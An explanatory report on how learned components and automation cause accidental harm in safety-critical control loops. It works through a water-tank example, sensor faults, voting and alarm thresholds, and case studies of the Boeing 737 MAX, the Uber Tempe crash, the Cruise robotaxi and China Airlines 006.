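# Accidental harm from AI in safety-critical control loops

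## Control loops, protection layers and what counts as an accident

A control system keeps a physical process near a desired state, for example by regulating the pressure in a boiler, the chlorine in a town's water or the speed of a train. Engineers call the system safety-critical when losing control of the process could injure people or seriously damage property or the environment. Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), by the US standards agency NIST, covers sixteen critical infrastructure sectors, from dams to hospitals, all of which use OT.

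For most of their history, safety-critical control systems have run on rules that engineers wrote. Companies now add learned components, which are software whose behaviour comes from training on data. A learned component can be wrong in ways that nobody chose, and if its output controls a valve or a brake, the mistake has physical effects. Whether it harms anyone depends on how the control loop works and what else in the plant could stop the error.

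### A tank and its control loop

A control loop is a repeating cycle. A sensor measures some property of the process and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a setpoint, the target value for that property, and computes an action. An actuator, such as a valve or a motor, carries out the action, the process changes, and the sensor measures it again. NIST gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives actuators in a fixed, repeated cycle.

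A water tank is enough to show the mechanism. The tank has a floor of 10 m² and walls 5 m high. Water leaves at a fixed 0.02 m³ per second. A valve on the inlet can let in anything from 0 to 0.05 m³ per second, and the setpoint for the level is 3 m. On every cycle the controller computes:

inflow = 0.02 + 0.01 × (3 − measured level)

At 3 m the second term is zero, so inflow equals outflow and the level stays constant. At 2 m the controller sets the inflow to 0.03 m³ per second, and the surplus of 0.01 m³ per second, spread over 10 m² of floor, raises the water by 1 mm each second. The level changes at a rate of (inflow − outflow) ÷ floor area, which here is 0.001 × (3 − level) metres per second. The correction therefore weakens as the level nears the setpoint, and the remaining gap shrinks to about 37% of its size every 1,000 seconds. A tank that starts at 2 m reaches 2.63 m after 17 minutes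 and 2.86 m after 33.

Above 3 m, this formula gives an inflow smaller than the outflow, and at 5 m it gives zero. So the tank cannot overflow as long as the reading, setpoint and arithmetic are correct and the valve works. The tank overflows fastest if the inlet stays fully open. It then gains 0.03 m³ per second, so the water rises 3 mm per second and goes from 3 m to the rim in 667 seconds, or about eleven minutes.

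Real plants stack loops on top of one another. As NIST describes, one loop may supply the setpoint for another, and a supervisory controller may send new setpoints to many local controllers at once. For the tank, the supervisory controller could be a program that raises the setpoint to 3.5 m every night because electricity for pumping is cheap then. The local formula stays the same, with 3.5 in place of 3.

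### The trip, and why engineers keep it separate

A second device closes the inlet when the water reaches 4.5 m, whatever inflow the controller has commanded. This kind of automatic protective shutdown is called a trip. The equipment that performs it is a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and valves or switches that brings a plant to a safe state when a measurement passes a limit. For the tank, it could be just a float switch, a relay and a second valve in the inlet pipe. If the inlet is stuck fully open, the water reaches the float after 500 seconds, leaving 167 seconds for the second valve to close before the tank spills.

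The ordinary controller continuously makes small adjustments, and its owner judges it by how well the plant runs. The safety instrumented system may do nothing for years and then have to act fully on a single occasion. A safety integrity level (SIL), one of four grades, limits how often the system may fail to act when needed.

A trip protects only against the danger it was designed for. NIST describes a safety instrumented system as reducing the likelihood or consequences of a "previously identified event", which for the tank's trip is overflow. If a faulty controller shuts the inlet, the tank runs dry from 3 m in 1,500 seconds and the trip never operates, because the level never goes near 4.5 m. Where the tank feeds cooling water to a furnace, running dry may well be a worse accident than overflowing. The trip can even cause the tank to run dry, because once it has closed the inlet at 4.5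 m, the fixed outflow empties the tank in under 40 minutes unless someone steps in. People decided in advance what counts as the safe state, based on a judgement about the whole plant.

*Integrated and Separate* (2017), a guide from the 61508 Association, an industry group named after the main functional safety standard, gives five reasons to keep the safety system separate from the control system. Separation reduces common-cause failures, in which one shared cause disables several supposedly independent parts. It leaves engineers free to alter and maintain the control system. It also makes the safety system easier to validate and to secure against tampering, and reduces the analysis needed to show that the design is sound. Most of these reasons concern the people who change and check the equipment more than the equipment itself. The 61508 Association notes that engineers change the control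 system far more often than the safety system. The case for separation is, if anything, stronger for a learned controller, which its owner may retrain every few months, because retraining the controller leaves a separate safety system unchanged.

In practice, control and safety systems are separated to varying degrees. At one end of the range described by the 61508 Association, the two systems share nothing and often come from different suppliers. Other designs add a simple data link, then a common network, then a common engineering workstation. At the far end, control and safety code run in the same logic unit, and their independence depends on internal partitions and third-party certification. In 2017 the group found shared networks increasingly common and shared logic units still rare. NIST likewise says that safety systems were historically fully stand-alone, but that some modern ones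 communicate with the control system. In *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity*, Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, asks for independence between control and safety functions "wherever reasonably practicable", which leaves room for exceptions. To judge how separate a plant's trip is, one therefore has to know which sensors, networks, tools and staff it shares with the controller.

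Learned components are seldom part of the trip. In *AI and Functional safety*, Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024) expected AI to be part of a safety function only "in rare cases", and pointed out that existing functional safety standards do not cover the extra steps it would need, such as preparing training data and monitoring for drift afterwards. They saw more use for AI around the safety system, such as reusing past hazard analyses or classifying equipment failures. These tasks are mostly harmless, but if a program misclassifies a dangerous valve failure, engineers may test that valve less often than they should.

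### Where AI sits in a plant

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published on 3 December, sets out where government cyber security agencies expect to find AI in such plants. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, wrote it with the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI, and the national cyber security bodies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. BP, Cisco and several security companies contributed. The advice is voluntary. In its summary, NSA (2025) told owners to use AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks, to push data out to a separate AI system where appropriate, and to keep a human involved in critical decisions.

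The guidance uses the Purdue model, which sorts a plant's computers into levels by their distance from the physical process. The third column below applies the model to the tank.

| Level | Equipment | In the tank example | AI uses the agencies list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Level sensor, inlet valve | Source of data for training models and for spotting large deviations |
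| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | The PLC that runs the formula | Small pre-trained models for anomaly detection, load balancing and maintaining a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Supervisory control systems, operator screens | The screen where an operator changes the setpoint | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3: site-wide systems | Production management, data archives | Months of stored levels and valve positions | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
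| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate computing | Billing, planning, purchasing | Language models and AI agents for workflow; analysis of plant and office data together |

According to CISA and its partners, predictive models are typically used at Levels 0 to 3 and large language models at Levels 4 and 5, potentially on data exported from the plant. Their table lists both established and potential uses without counts, so it does not show how common any of them is. It also uses a very broad definition of AI that includes even hand-written PLC routines and some safety instrumented systems. The agencies narrow their own scope to machine learning, language models and AI agents, and the risks of interest here are those of learned components.

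A Purdue level shows where software runs but is a poor guide to what the software can do to the process. An optimiser on the business network that writes a new setpoint every night has more power over the tank than a model inside the PLC that only flags unusual valve noises. It is more useful to classify software by where its output enters the loop, which gives four roles.

An AI system may have a purely advisory role. For example, it might predict for the operator that the inlet valve will probably stick within a month, and a person then decides what to do. Its mistakes can affect the water only through someone's decision or failure to make one.

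A model may estimate a quantity that the controller uses. For example, if the level sensor is unreliable, a model may infer the level from a camera image, or from pump currents and pipe pressures, and the formula then uses this estimate as the measured level. The inflow therefore depends on the model in every cycle, even though the model doesn't operate any valve and a plant manager could easily describe it as passive.

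An AI system may change setpoints, as the overnight optimiser does. The formula and the valve then move the level towards the new setpoint. If the optimiser sets 4.6 m, the level climbs from 3 m for about 46 minutes until it reaches the trip at 4.5 m, even though every part of the local loop has worked as designed.

Finally, it may drive actuators, with a trained controller replacing the formula and setting the inflow. The controller's output goes to the valve without any further calculation, and if the trip fails, a wrong command can make this tank overflow in eleven minutes.

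Other schemes sort AI by how much people stay involved. Myklebust and colleagues use three levels from Europe's aviation safety agency: AI that assists humans, AI that collaborates with them, and AI that operates autonomously. CISA and its partners use two categories. Recommendations from "more passive" systems can go through a plant's normal procedure for approving changes, while active systems are "directly influencing control", and their problems can escalate before operators notice. They advise owners to limit active control without a human in the loop, and write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for OT. Both schemes are useful, but neither has an obvious place for the estimator, which supplies the level reading without recommending an action or issuing a command.

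### Faults, failures and hazards

Engineers have precise terms for how systems go wrong, but they do not all use them the same way. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the broadest definitions. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the actual or presumed cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant for years and becomes active only when it produces an error. Many errors never lead to a failure.

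*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) follows a different standard, in which the error comes first and the fault is its manifestation in the software. Khlaaf notes that the terms' meanings vary across standards. The sequence used by Avižienis and colleagues, from fault to error to failure, suits control loops better because it separates the cause from the wrong number it leaves in the controller's memory.

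A hazard is distinct from a fault, an error or a failure. Khlaaf defines it as a condition that can result in harm, and risk as the combination of how likely the hazard is and how severe its effects would be. If a camera-based model estimates the level in a tank of acid but never saw foam during training, the fault is the gap in the training data, which stays dormant until foam first appears. The error is the wrong level that the model passes to the controller, and the failure is the wrong inflow. The hazard is a tank filling towards its rim with people working below, and the harm, if it occurs, is acid spilling onto them.

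The chain can stop at any stage, and it can also start partway through. A controller that freezes with the inflow at exactly 0.02 m³ per second has failed, but if the level was at 3 m it stays there and no hazard follows. The optimiser with its 4.6 m setpoint, however, may be meeting its specification if nobody wrote the trip limit into it. A central point for Khlaaf is that safety engineers look for the harm a system can do while it meets its requirements, as well as the harm it does when it breaks. Avižienis and colleagues similarly count it as a failure when the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. This matters a good deal for learned components, because the training data stand in for much of the specification and nobody can read through them to check that they are complete.

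### Accident, misuse and attack

An accident, as the term is used here, is harm that nobody intended. In an attack, someone interferes with the system to cause harm or disruption. In misuse, which falls between the two, a person with legitimate access knowingly uses the system in a way that its rules or purpose exclude, often without wanting harm. Suppose an operator disables the tank's trip for a weekend because it keeps stopping production for no good reason, and the tank overflows. The operator acted deliberately, but the overflow is still an accident. Avižienis and colleagues put such acts in a separate class, the intentional but nonmalicious fault. Only people's intent counts, so a trained controller that overfills the tank because its training rewarded throughput causes an accident, provided that no designer, owner, operator or outsider wanted the result.

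Menon and Vidalis distinguish safety from security by intent, with safety concerning accidental failures that result in harm and security concerning malicious attack. Adelard's *If it's not secure it's not safe* distinguishes them by direction, so that safety protects the environment from the system and security protects the system from the environment. An intruder who floods a treatment works is purely a security matter under the first definition but belongs to both fields under the second. Young and Leveson's *Systems thinking for safety and security* treats preventing losses as a task the two professions share, and Leveson (2020) proposes a single definition that covers both. That wider view is useful for finding out what a plant can withstand, but asking whether AI can cause harm without anyone intending it requires distinguishing safety from security by intent.

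The water rises the same way whatever the cause. Suppose the inlet is fully open and the level is climbing 3 mm per second. An estimator may have misread foam, an operator may have forced the valve open to build up a reserve before maintenance, or an intruder may have sent the command from another country. The float switch at 4.5 m responds only to the level, so a working trip stops the flood in all three cases, and its designer did not need to predict which would occur.

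An intruder who wants to cause a flood has a reason to disable the float switch first, and will look for a way to do it. In an accident nobody is trying to disable the switch, so a misreading estimator defeats the trip only if the two share something, such as a sensor, a power supply or a mistaken assumption about the process. A safeguard that an attacker has beaten may therefore still protect well against accidents. It is harder to argue that a plant safe from attack is also safe from accidents, because a plant with no outside connection and no enemies can still have an estimator that has never encountered foam.

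## How a controller acts on a wrong sensor reading

A controller gets information about the process only through its sensors. The tank's formula uses the measured level as if it were the real one, so when the two differ, it computes an inflow suited to the wrong level.

Suppose the level sensor freezes at 2.5 m while the tank is filling. The formula then gives an inflow of 0.02 + 0.01 × (3 − 2.5) = 0.025 m³ per second on every cycle from then on. Water still leaves at 0.02 m³ per second, so the true level rises by 0.5 mm per second, or 1.8 m per hour. It passes the 3 m setpoint after about 17 minutes and keeps rising. The operator's screen still shows a tank half a metre below target with its inlet slightly more open than usual, which at a glance looks much like a tank filling normally.

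If the trip has its own float switch, it acts at 4.5 m, about 67 minutes after the sensor froze. If the trip reads the frozen sensor, it also receives 2.5 m and never acts. The tank then overflows about 83 minutes after the sensor froze, although all the software has run correctly.

### How gauges go wrong

A frozen value is one of six common sensor faults. The table shows how each fault affects the tank, leaving out the trip. The tank starts at its 3 m setpoint in every case except the frozen one.

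| Fault | What the sensor reports | What the tank does |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | A level that is always 0.6 m too low | Settles at 3.6 m while the screen shows 3.0 m |
| Drift | An error that grows by 1 cm a day | Rises 1 cm a day while the screen shows 3.0 m |
| Frozen value | 2.5 m on every cycle | Rises 1.8 m an hour until it overflows |
| Spike | Zero for one second, then the true level | Gains 3 mm, then returns to normal |
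| Dropout | Nothing, which the software records as zero | Overflows in about 11 minutes |
| Wrong unit | Feet, where the formula expects metres | Falls to 0.91 m and stays there |

The size of the error matters less than whether the reading still changes with the water level. A biased sensor's reading still rises when the level rises, so the loop corrects itself but settles at the wrong height. If the sensor freezes or drops out, the reading stops responding to the level, and the controller won't close the valve however high the water rises.

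Drift is dangerous because it doesn't show on the operator's chart. The controller keeps adjusting the inflow until the reading returns to 3.0 m, so the chart stays flat for months while the true level slowly rises. At 1 cm a day, the level would reach the trip height after 150 days.

### Errors that a learned component adds

A learned component can produce a wrong value even when every sensor that feeds it works. It may misclassify an object, for example by labelling a pedestrian as a vehicle, or miss the object altogether. It may also give a confident estimate under distribution shift, when the input is unlike anything in its training data.

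A classifier's confidence in a wrong answer comes partly from how engineers build it. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network trained to sort images of German traffic signs into 43 classes. Its last layer is a softmax, a function that turns the network's raw scores into 43 positive numbers that add up to 1. A network of this kind has no output for "none of these", so if the camera photographs an advertising poster, the 43 signs still share the whole total, and one may well get nearly all of it.

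A controller can often detect a broken sensor wire because the signal disappears. A missed object can be harder to detect. If a car's vision model misses a person, its output is the same as for an empty road, so the software that plans the car's path has nothing unusual to react to.

### Voting and plausibility checks

Engineers have long dealt with broken gauges by fitting several. With two sensors, a controller can detect a disagreement but can't tell which sensor is wrong. With three, it can use the middle reading, and a trip can act when any two readings pass the limit, an arrangement called two-out-of-three voting. If one of the tank's three sensors freezes at 2.5 m while the other two follow the water level, the middle reading also follows it, and the level settles at 3 m as usual.

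The benefit of two-out-of-three voting is large if the sensors fail independently. If each sensor has probability p of being faulty when a trip is needed, at least two of the three are faulty with probability 3p² − 2p³. For p = 0.01 that is about 0.0003, roughly 34 times lower than for a single sensor. Voting also prevents most needless shutdowns, since a single false high reading can't trip the plant.

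Plausibility checks compare a reading with what the process can physically do. The tank's level must lie between 0 and 5 m, and it can't rise faster than 3 mm or fall faster than 2 mm per second. These two rules catch the spike and the dropout immediately, and the wrong unit as soon as a level of 3 m is sent in feet, as 9.84. The frozen sensor passes both rules but fails a water balance. With 0.025 m³ per second coming in and 0.02 going out, the level should rise 30 cm in ten minutes, but the reading stays the same. Finding the fault at that point leaves nearly an hour before the water reaches the trip. A constant bias passes all these checks, and only a second measurement can reveal it.

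The gauge could be replaced by three cameras around the tank, each feeding a copy of the same trained model. If foam covers the surface, all three copies report 2.9 m whatever the real level is, so voting doesn't catch the error. Because the three channels fail together, the probability of failure is no longer 3p² − 2p³ but roughly the probability of foam. Adding more cameras hardly helps. Avoiding this failure requires channels that measure in different ways, such as a float beside a camera.

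Plausibility checks are also less likely to catch a trained model's errors, because the model tends to produce reasonable-looking values like those it saw in training. Broken gauges often produce absurd values that simple rules can reject. A level of 2.9 m is well within range and close to the setpoint. The formula responds with an inflow of 0.021 m³ per second, just 5% above the outflow, so a flow meter that reads 5% low would hide the imbalance. The water still rises 36 cm an hour, and from 3 m it reaches the rim in about five and a half hours.

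Another approach is to check the input instead of the output. Arshadizadeh and colleagues used SafeML, a method that measures how far incoming data lie from the training data. Their version compares an image with the training images in each of the three colour channels and estimates how likely a difference that large would be by chance. If that probability is 1% or less in any channel, the software marks the classification as unreliable and the vehicle falls back to a simpler form of cruise control. They demonstrated it on a simulated platoon of vehicles. The method suits images that look different overall, such as those taken in fog or glare. It would probably do less well with ordinary colours in an unfamiliar arrangement, such as a person lying under a car.

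### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two airliner crashes show how much harm a wrong sensor reading can do even when the controller has no learned component. Lion Air flight 610 crashed near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s with flight control software called MCAS.

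MCAS used the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle is too large, the wing stalls. When the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and the measured angle passed a threshold, MCAS followed fixed rules to push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The 737 MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight, because the aircraft's two computers took turns and the one in charge did not use the other's sensor. Code7700, a pilot's website, contrasts this with true fly-by-wire aircraft, whose computers constantly check each other and reject bad data.

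On the Lion Air aircraft, the left sensor had a bias of 21°. Mechanics had fitted it the day before, and the installation test had not revealed the error. MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times in the last six and a half minutes of the flight. The captain countered most of these movements with the trim switches on his control column, but each use of the switches reset MCAS, which could act again five seconds later. Boeing had limited a single activation to 2.5° of stabiliser movement but had not adequately assessed the combined effect of repeated activations.

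On the Ethiopian aircraft, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5° in three quarters of a second shortly after take-off, while the right sensor showed about 15°. A plausibility check could have rejected the 74.5° reading, since an airliner can't fly at that angle in a normal climb. The same check might well have missed Lion Air's steady 21° bias. Comparing the left and right sensors would have exposed both faults. The display software had an alert for such a disagreement, but a coding error made it work only for airlines that had bought an optional indicator, which Lion Air had not bought.

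Boeing used a single sensor because its hazard analysis rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", a grade that allows one failure per 100,000 flight hours. The next grade up, "hazardous", allows only one per ten million, which generally requires two sensors. In giving the lower rating, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within about three seconds. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, which had the same faulty sensor, the crew landed safely but took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem and cut off the electric trim.

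Investigators disagreed about how much weight to give the pilots' actions in the Ethiopian crash. According to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, the Ethiopian authorities gave the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, triggered by erroneous sensor input, and US investigators contested their report. France's accident investigators, BEA (2023), accepted the findings on MCAS but wanted a fuller analysis of the crew's performance, especially before MCAS first activated. Neither objection excuses the design, because MCAS was deterministic and responded to a false angle with the same nose-down command every time.

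### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and that the driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

The error arose when Uber's software went from detecting objects to predicting their paths. The software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then used the object's past positions and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle, to predict where it would go. The software assigned no goal to objects classified as "other" and treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its past positions.

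| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary and along the left lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
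| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The pedestrian was walking across the road the whole time, but none of the predictions in the table had her crossing it. Each time the software changed her class, it discarded her past positions, which were the evidence that she was moving sideways. It never classified her as a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. A wrong class might have done little harm if it had stayed the same or if the software had kept her past positions.

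The software recognised the emergency too late for the car to stop. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and restricted how quickly it could build up, so the car needed about 42 m to stop from 45 mph (72 km/h). The car was 74 m from the pedestrian 3.9 seconds before impact, but only about 22 m away when the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact. The software then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it was worried about false alarms. Uber had also programmed the car not to brake hard just to soften a collision it could no longer avoid. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. The human operator, who was supposed to take over, had been looking down for most of the last six seconds.

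Volvo had fitted the car with its own emergency braking system, which was close to an independent trip, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for ranking competing commands. Volvo later ran simulations for the NTSB with 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because they come from the manufacturer and assume ideal sensors.

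Uber changed its software to keep an object's past positions when the object's classification changes. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is good evidence that Uber found the fault, but weaker evidence that the software would respond correctly to another unusual pedestrian, because Uber's engineers already knew what had happened in this case.

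### The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi's software tracked her correctly until the robotaxi hit her. It then drove on with her underneath for about 20 feet (6 m), according to the investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. She survived.

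The engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical causes and found that the car had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan before the impact, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The software then classified the collision as a side impact, and its response to a side impact was to pull over. Cruise gave the same explanation in a statement.

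Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* cites the same analysis for two more errors that followed. The car misjudged its position and did not register that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. Its left wide-angle camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs until the final stop, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked her. Exponent found no fault in the sensors. According to The Autopian, the car eventually stopped because of a wheel-speed fault, not because it had sensed a person.

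A second camera running the same software would probably not have helped, because the image was already good enough. A simple physical check might have helped more, such as a contact sensor under the car that blocks further movement.

Koopman (2024), who reconstructed the crash from the two reports, notes that both exclude safety engineering from their scope and that Exponent's is redacted. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel, the law firm behind the main report, had Cruise and its owner GM as clients. The errors described here embarrass Cruise, so they are probably real, but the reports may have left out other causes.

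Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles in November 2023. According to its filing, as quoted by the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, a car may try to pull over after a collision "instead of remaining stationary", for example when a pedestrian is low on the ground in its path. Cruise stated that the updated software would have kept the car still on 2 October. Pulling over after a minor collision is normally safer because it gets the car out of traffic, but it is more dangerous than staying still when a person is under the car. The software chose between the two based on an incorrect assessment of the crash.

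## How automation hides or dismisses warning signs

In the crashes described so far, the controller acted on a wrong reading or interpretation. But a fault can also show up correctly in a plant's data without anyone acting on it. The controller may compensate for the fault so well that nobody notices, engineers may have set an alarm threshold too high to catch it, or a model may classify it as normal because the plant has changed.

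### Compensation

Suppose the tank develops a leak that grows by 0.001 m³ per second every day. Under the simple formula, the level would drop by 10 cm a day, and someone would probably notice within a week. But most industrial controllers add a second term that keeps increasing the correction while any gap remains. With that term, the level stays at about 3 m and the inlet valve opens a little further each day. The valve starts 40% open and is fully open after 30 days. The controller then can't increase the inflow any further, but the leak keeps growing, and the tank runs dry about 20 hours later.

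An alarm on the water level would not go off for a month, and would then give less than a day's warning. The valve position shows the leak from the start, but staff who judge the tank by its level have no reason to check the valve.

On 19 February 1985, the autopilot of a China Airlines Boeing 747 compensated for a failed engine in much the same way. Flight 006 was cruising at 41,000 feet from Taipei to Los Angeles with 274 people on board. According to the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the outer right engine failed to speed up with the other three and flamed out a minute and a half later. The uneven thrust pulled the aircraft to the right. To counter this, the autopilot turned the control wheel to the left, which moves surfaces on the wings. It could not move the rudder, which pilots would normally use to correct the imbalance.

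| Time | Control wheel | Aircraft's bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10:11:10 | Roughly centred | Level |
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | At the limit | Level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right |

The bank angle hardly changed for two and a half minutes, while the control wheel turned steadily towards its limit. The captain did not regularly check the wheel, and he was concentrating on the falling airspeed. At 10:14:50 he switched off the autopilot to lower the nose faster. The aircraft rolled onto its back and dived, and he regained control only at about 9,500 feet. Two people suffered serious injuries, and the dive tore off parts of the tail.

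The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments. It listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor and found that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. The crew knew about the engine, which the flight engineer was trying to restart, but not how little control the autopilot had left. The same engine had lost thrust on two other flights in the previous four days, and both had continued safely.

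The cognitive scientist Donald Norman used this accident in *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989), a paper for the Royal Society that appeared in print in 1990, to argue that such accidents come from too little feedback rather than too much automation. An autopilot can do its job without signalling that it is working harder than usual, so designers tend to leave the signal out. A human co-pilot holding the wheel would probably have remarked that he was correcting more and more. Norman described the crew as unaware of the developing problem, which is only partly right, because they knew about the engine trouble but not about the autopilot's growing corrections to the wheel.

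Norman's other autopilot case fits the argument better. In a 1987 report, an airliner's second officer noticed that a fuel tank was emptying although it wasn't supposed to be feeding any engine. The captain saw only then that the wheel was turned to the right. The autopilot had been balancing an aircraft with about 2,000 pounds (900 kg) more fuel on one side than the other. When Norman took part in a simulator replay, the second officer missed the turned wheel even though he had read the report.

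Norman thought that any competent programmer could write an alarm for a turned wheel. He considered it an unsolved problem to detect unusual effort in whatever part fails next without overwhelming the crew with alarms. A learned controller that coordinates many actuators could make this harder, because it may spread the extra effort so thinly that no single valve or motor looks unusual.

A drone's rotor speeds can give some warning that it is close to losing control. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2025) describes 247 flights of a four-rotor drone with propeller damage of 0, 10 or 15%. At 10% the drone flew almost normally. At 15% it occasionally lost control in demanding conditions, and at around 30% it did so consistently. The researchers measured how closely each rotor-speed reading resembled the one before it, which requires no model of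 the drone. This resemblance tends to grow as a system nears instability, because the system takes longer to recover from small disturbances. With 15% damage, it was higher than in an undamaged flight about 76% of the time. With 10% damage, it was higher only 59% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The signal is therefore weakest when there is most time to act, and an alarm sensitive enough to use it would also go off on many healthy flights.

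### False alarms and the alarm threshold

Suppose a monitor checks the tank's data once per shift and a fault occurs in 1 shift out of 1,000. The monitor detects 99% of faults and gives a false alarm in 1% of healthy shifts. Over 100,000 shifts there are 100 faults, and it detects 99 of them. The other 99,900 shifts produce 999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, or about 9%. In general:

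share of alarms that are real = p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

When faults are rare, false alarms outnumber real ones unless the false alarm rate is even lower than the fault rate. With three shifts a day, staff at a tank would get an alarm about once a month and find a real fault about once a year. They might well start checking alarms less carefully or ask for a higher alarm threshold.

To estimate how many faults a higher threshold would miss, suppose the monitor scores every shift. Scores for healthy shifts average 0 and scores for faulty ones average 4.65, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 99% of faulty shifts and 1% of healthy ones. *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) uses costs of $25,000 for a missed failure of a computer-controlled machine tool and $500 for a false alarm.

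| Threshold | False alarms per 100,000 shifts | Faults missed out of 100 | Alarms that are real | Cost of both errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 999 | 1 | 1 in 11 | $525,000 |
| 3.09 | 100 | 6 | 1 in 2 | About $200,000 |
| 3.72 | 10 | 18 | 9 in 10 | About $450,000 |

The middle threshold is the cheapest, so a factory that counts only these costs would sensibly accept missing six faults in a hundred. If a missed fault could kill someone and the factory's owner put its cost at $10 million, the lowest threshold would be by far the cheapest. A supplier that tunes a monitor to save on maintenance may therefore set the threshold too high for safety.

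Raising the threshold mostly causes the monitor to miss faint faults. An early fault that scores 3 on average has a 75% chance of detection at the lowest threshold, 46% at the middle one and 24% at the highest. If the fault persists and grows, the monitor can still catch it on a later shift, so a higher threshold often delays the alarm rather than preventing it. A day's delay may not matter for a tank, but the one-second delay that Uber had added to avoid false alarms used up most of the time its test car had left to brake.

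Engineers usually choose the threshold by trial. *From PREVENTion to REACTion* (2025) tested a failure predictor on a system from the shipbuilder Fincantieri and found a good balance with thresholds between 7.5 and 9, on a range from 1.5 to 10.5. The results were quite sensitive to this choice. The tests used eight fault scenarios that the company supplied, so the threshold may not suit a fault that nobody thought of.

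Published test results can make alarms look more trustworthy than they would be in use, because test sets contain far more faults than real plants do. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (2025), a model detected 24 of 25 engines that needed maintenance and gave false alarms for 3 of the other 75, so 24 of its 27 alarms (89%) were correct. If one engine in 1,000 needed maintenance and the error rates stayed the same, about 2% of alarms would be correct.

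Continuous monitoring adds to the problem because even a low error rate per check can produce frequent false alarms. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a language-model agent that gave one false alarm in 20 tests on mostly healthy signals. Its developers called this much better than existing systems but expected more false alarms over longer periods of healthy operation. At a rate of 5% per check, hourly checks would produce more than one false alarm a day on average. CISA and its partners warn that such errors distract operators and can lead to further mistakes.

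### Drift

A monitor compares the plant with a record of normal behaviour, but the plant slowly drifts away from any fixed record. In the growing leak example, one monitor instead compares today's inflow with the average of the previous seven days and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds 0.005 m³ per second. Because the leak adds only 0.001 a day, the difference never exceeds 0.004, and the monitor raises no alarm even on the day the valve reaches its limit.

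A monitor that uses last year's inflow as its baseline gives an alarm on the sixth day, but it can also give false alarms. If the water company connects a new street and the outflow permanently rises by 0.006 m³ per second, the monitor gives an alarm every day until someone retrains it. If someone retrains it while the tank is leaking, the new baseline includes the leak.

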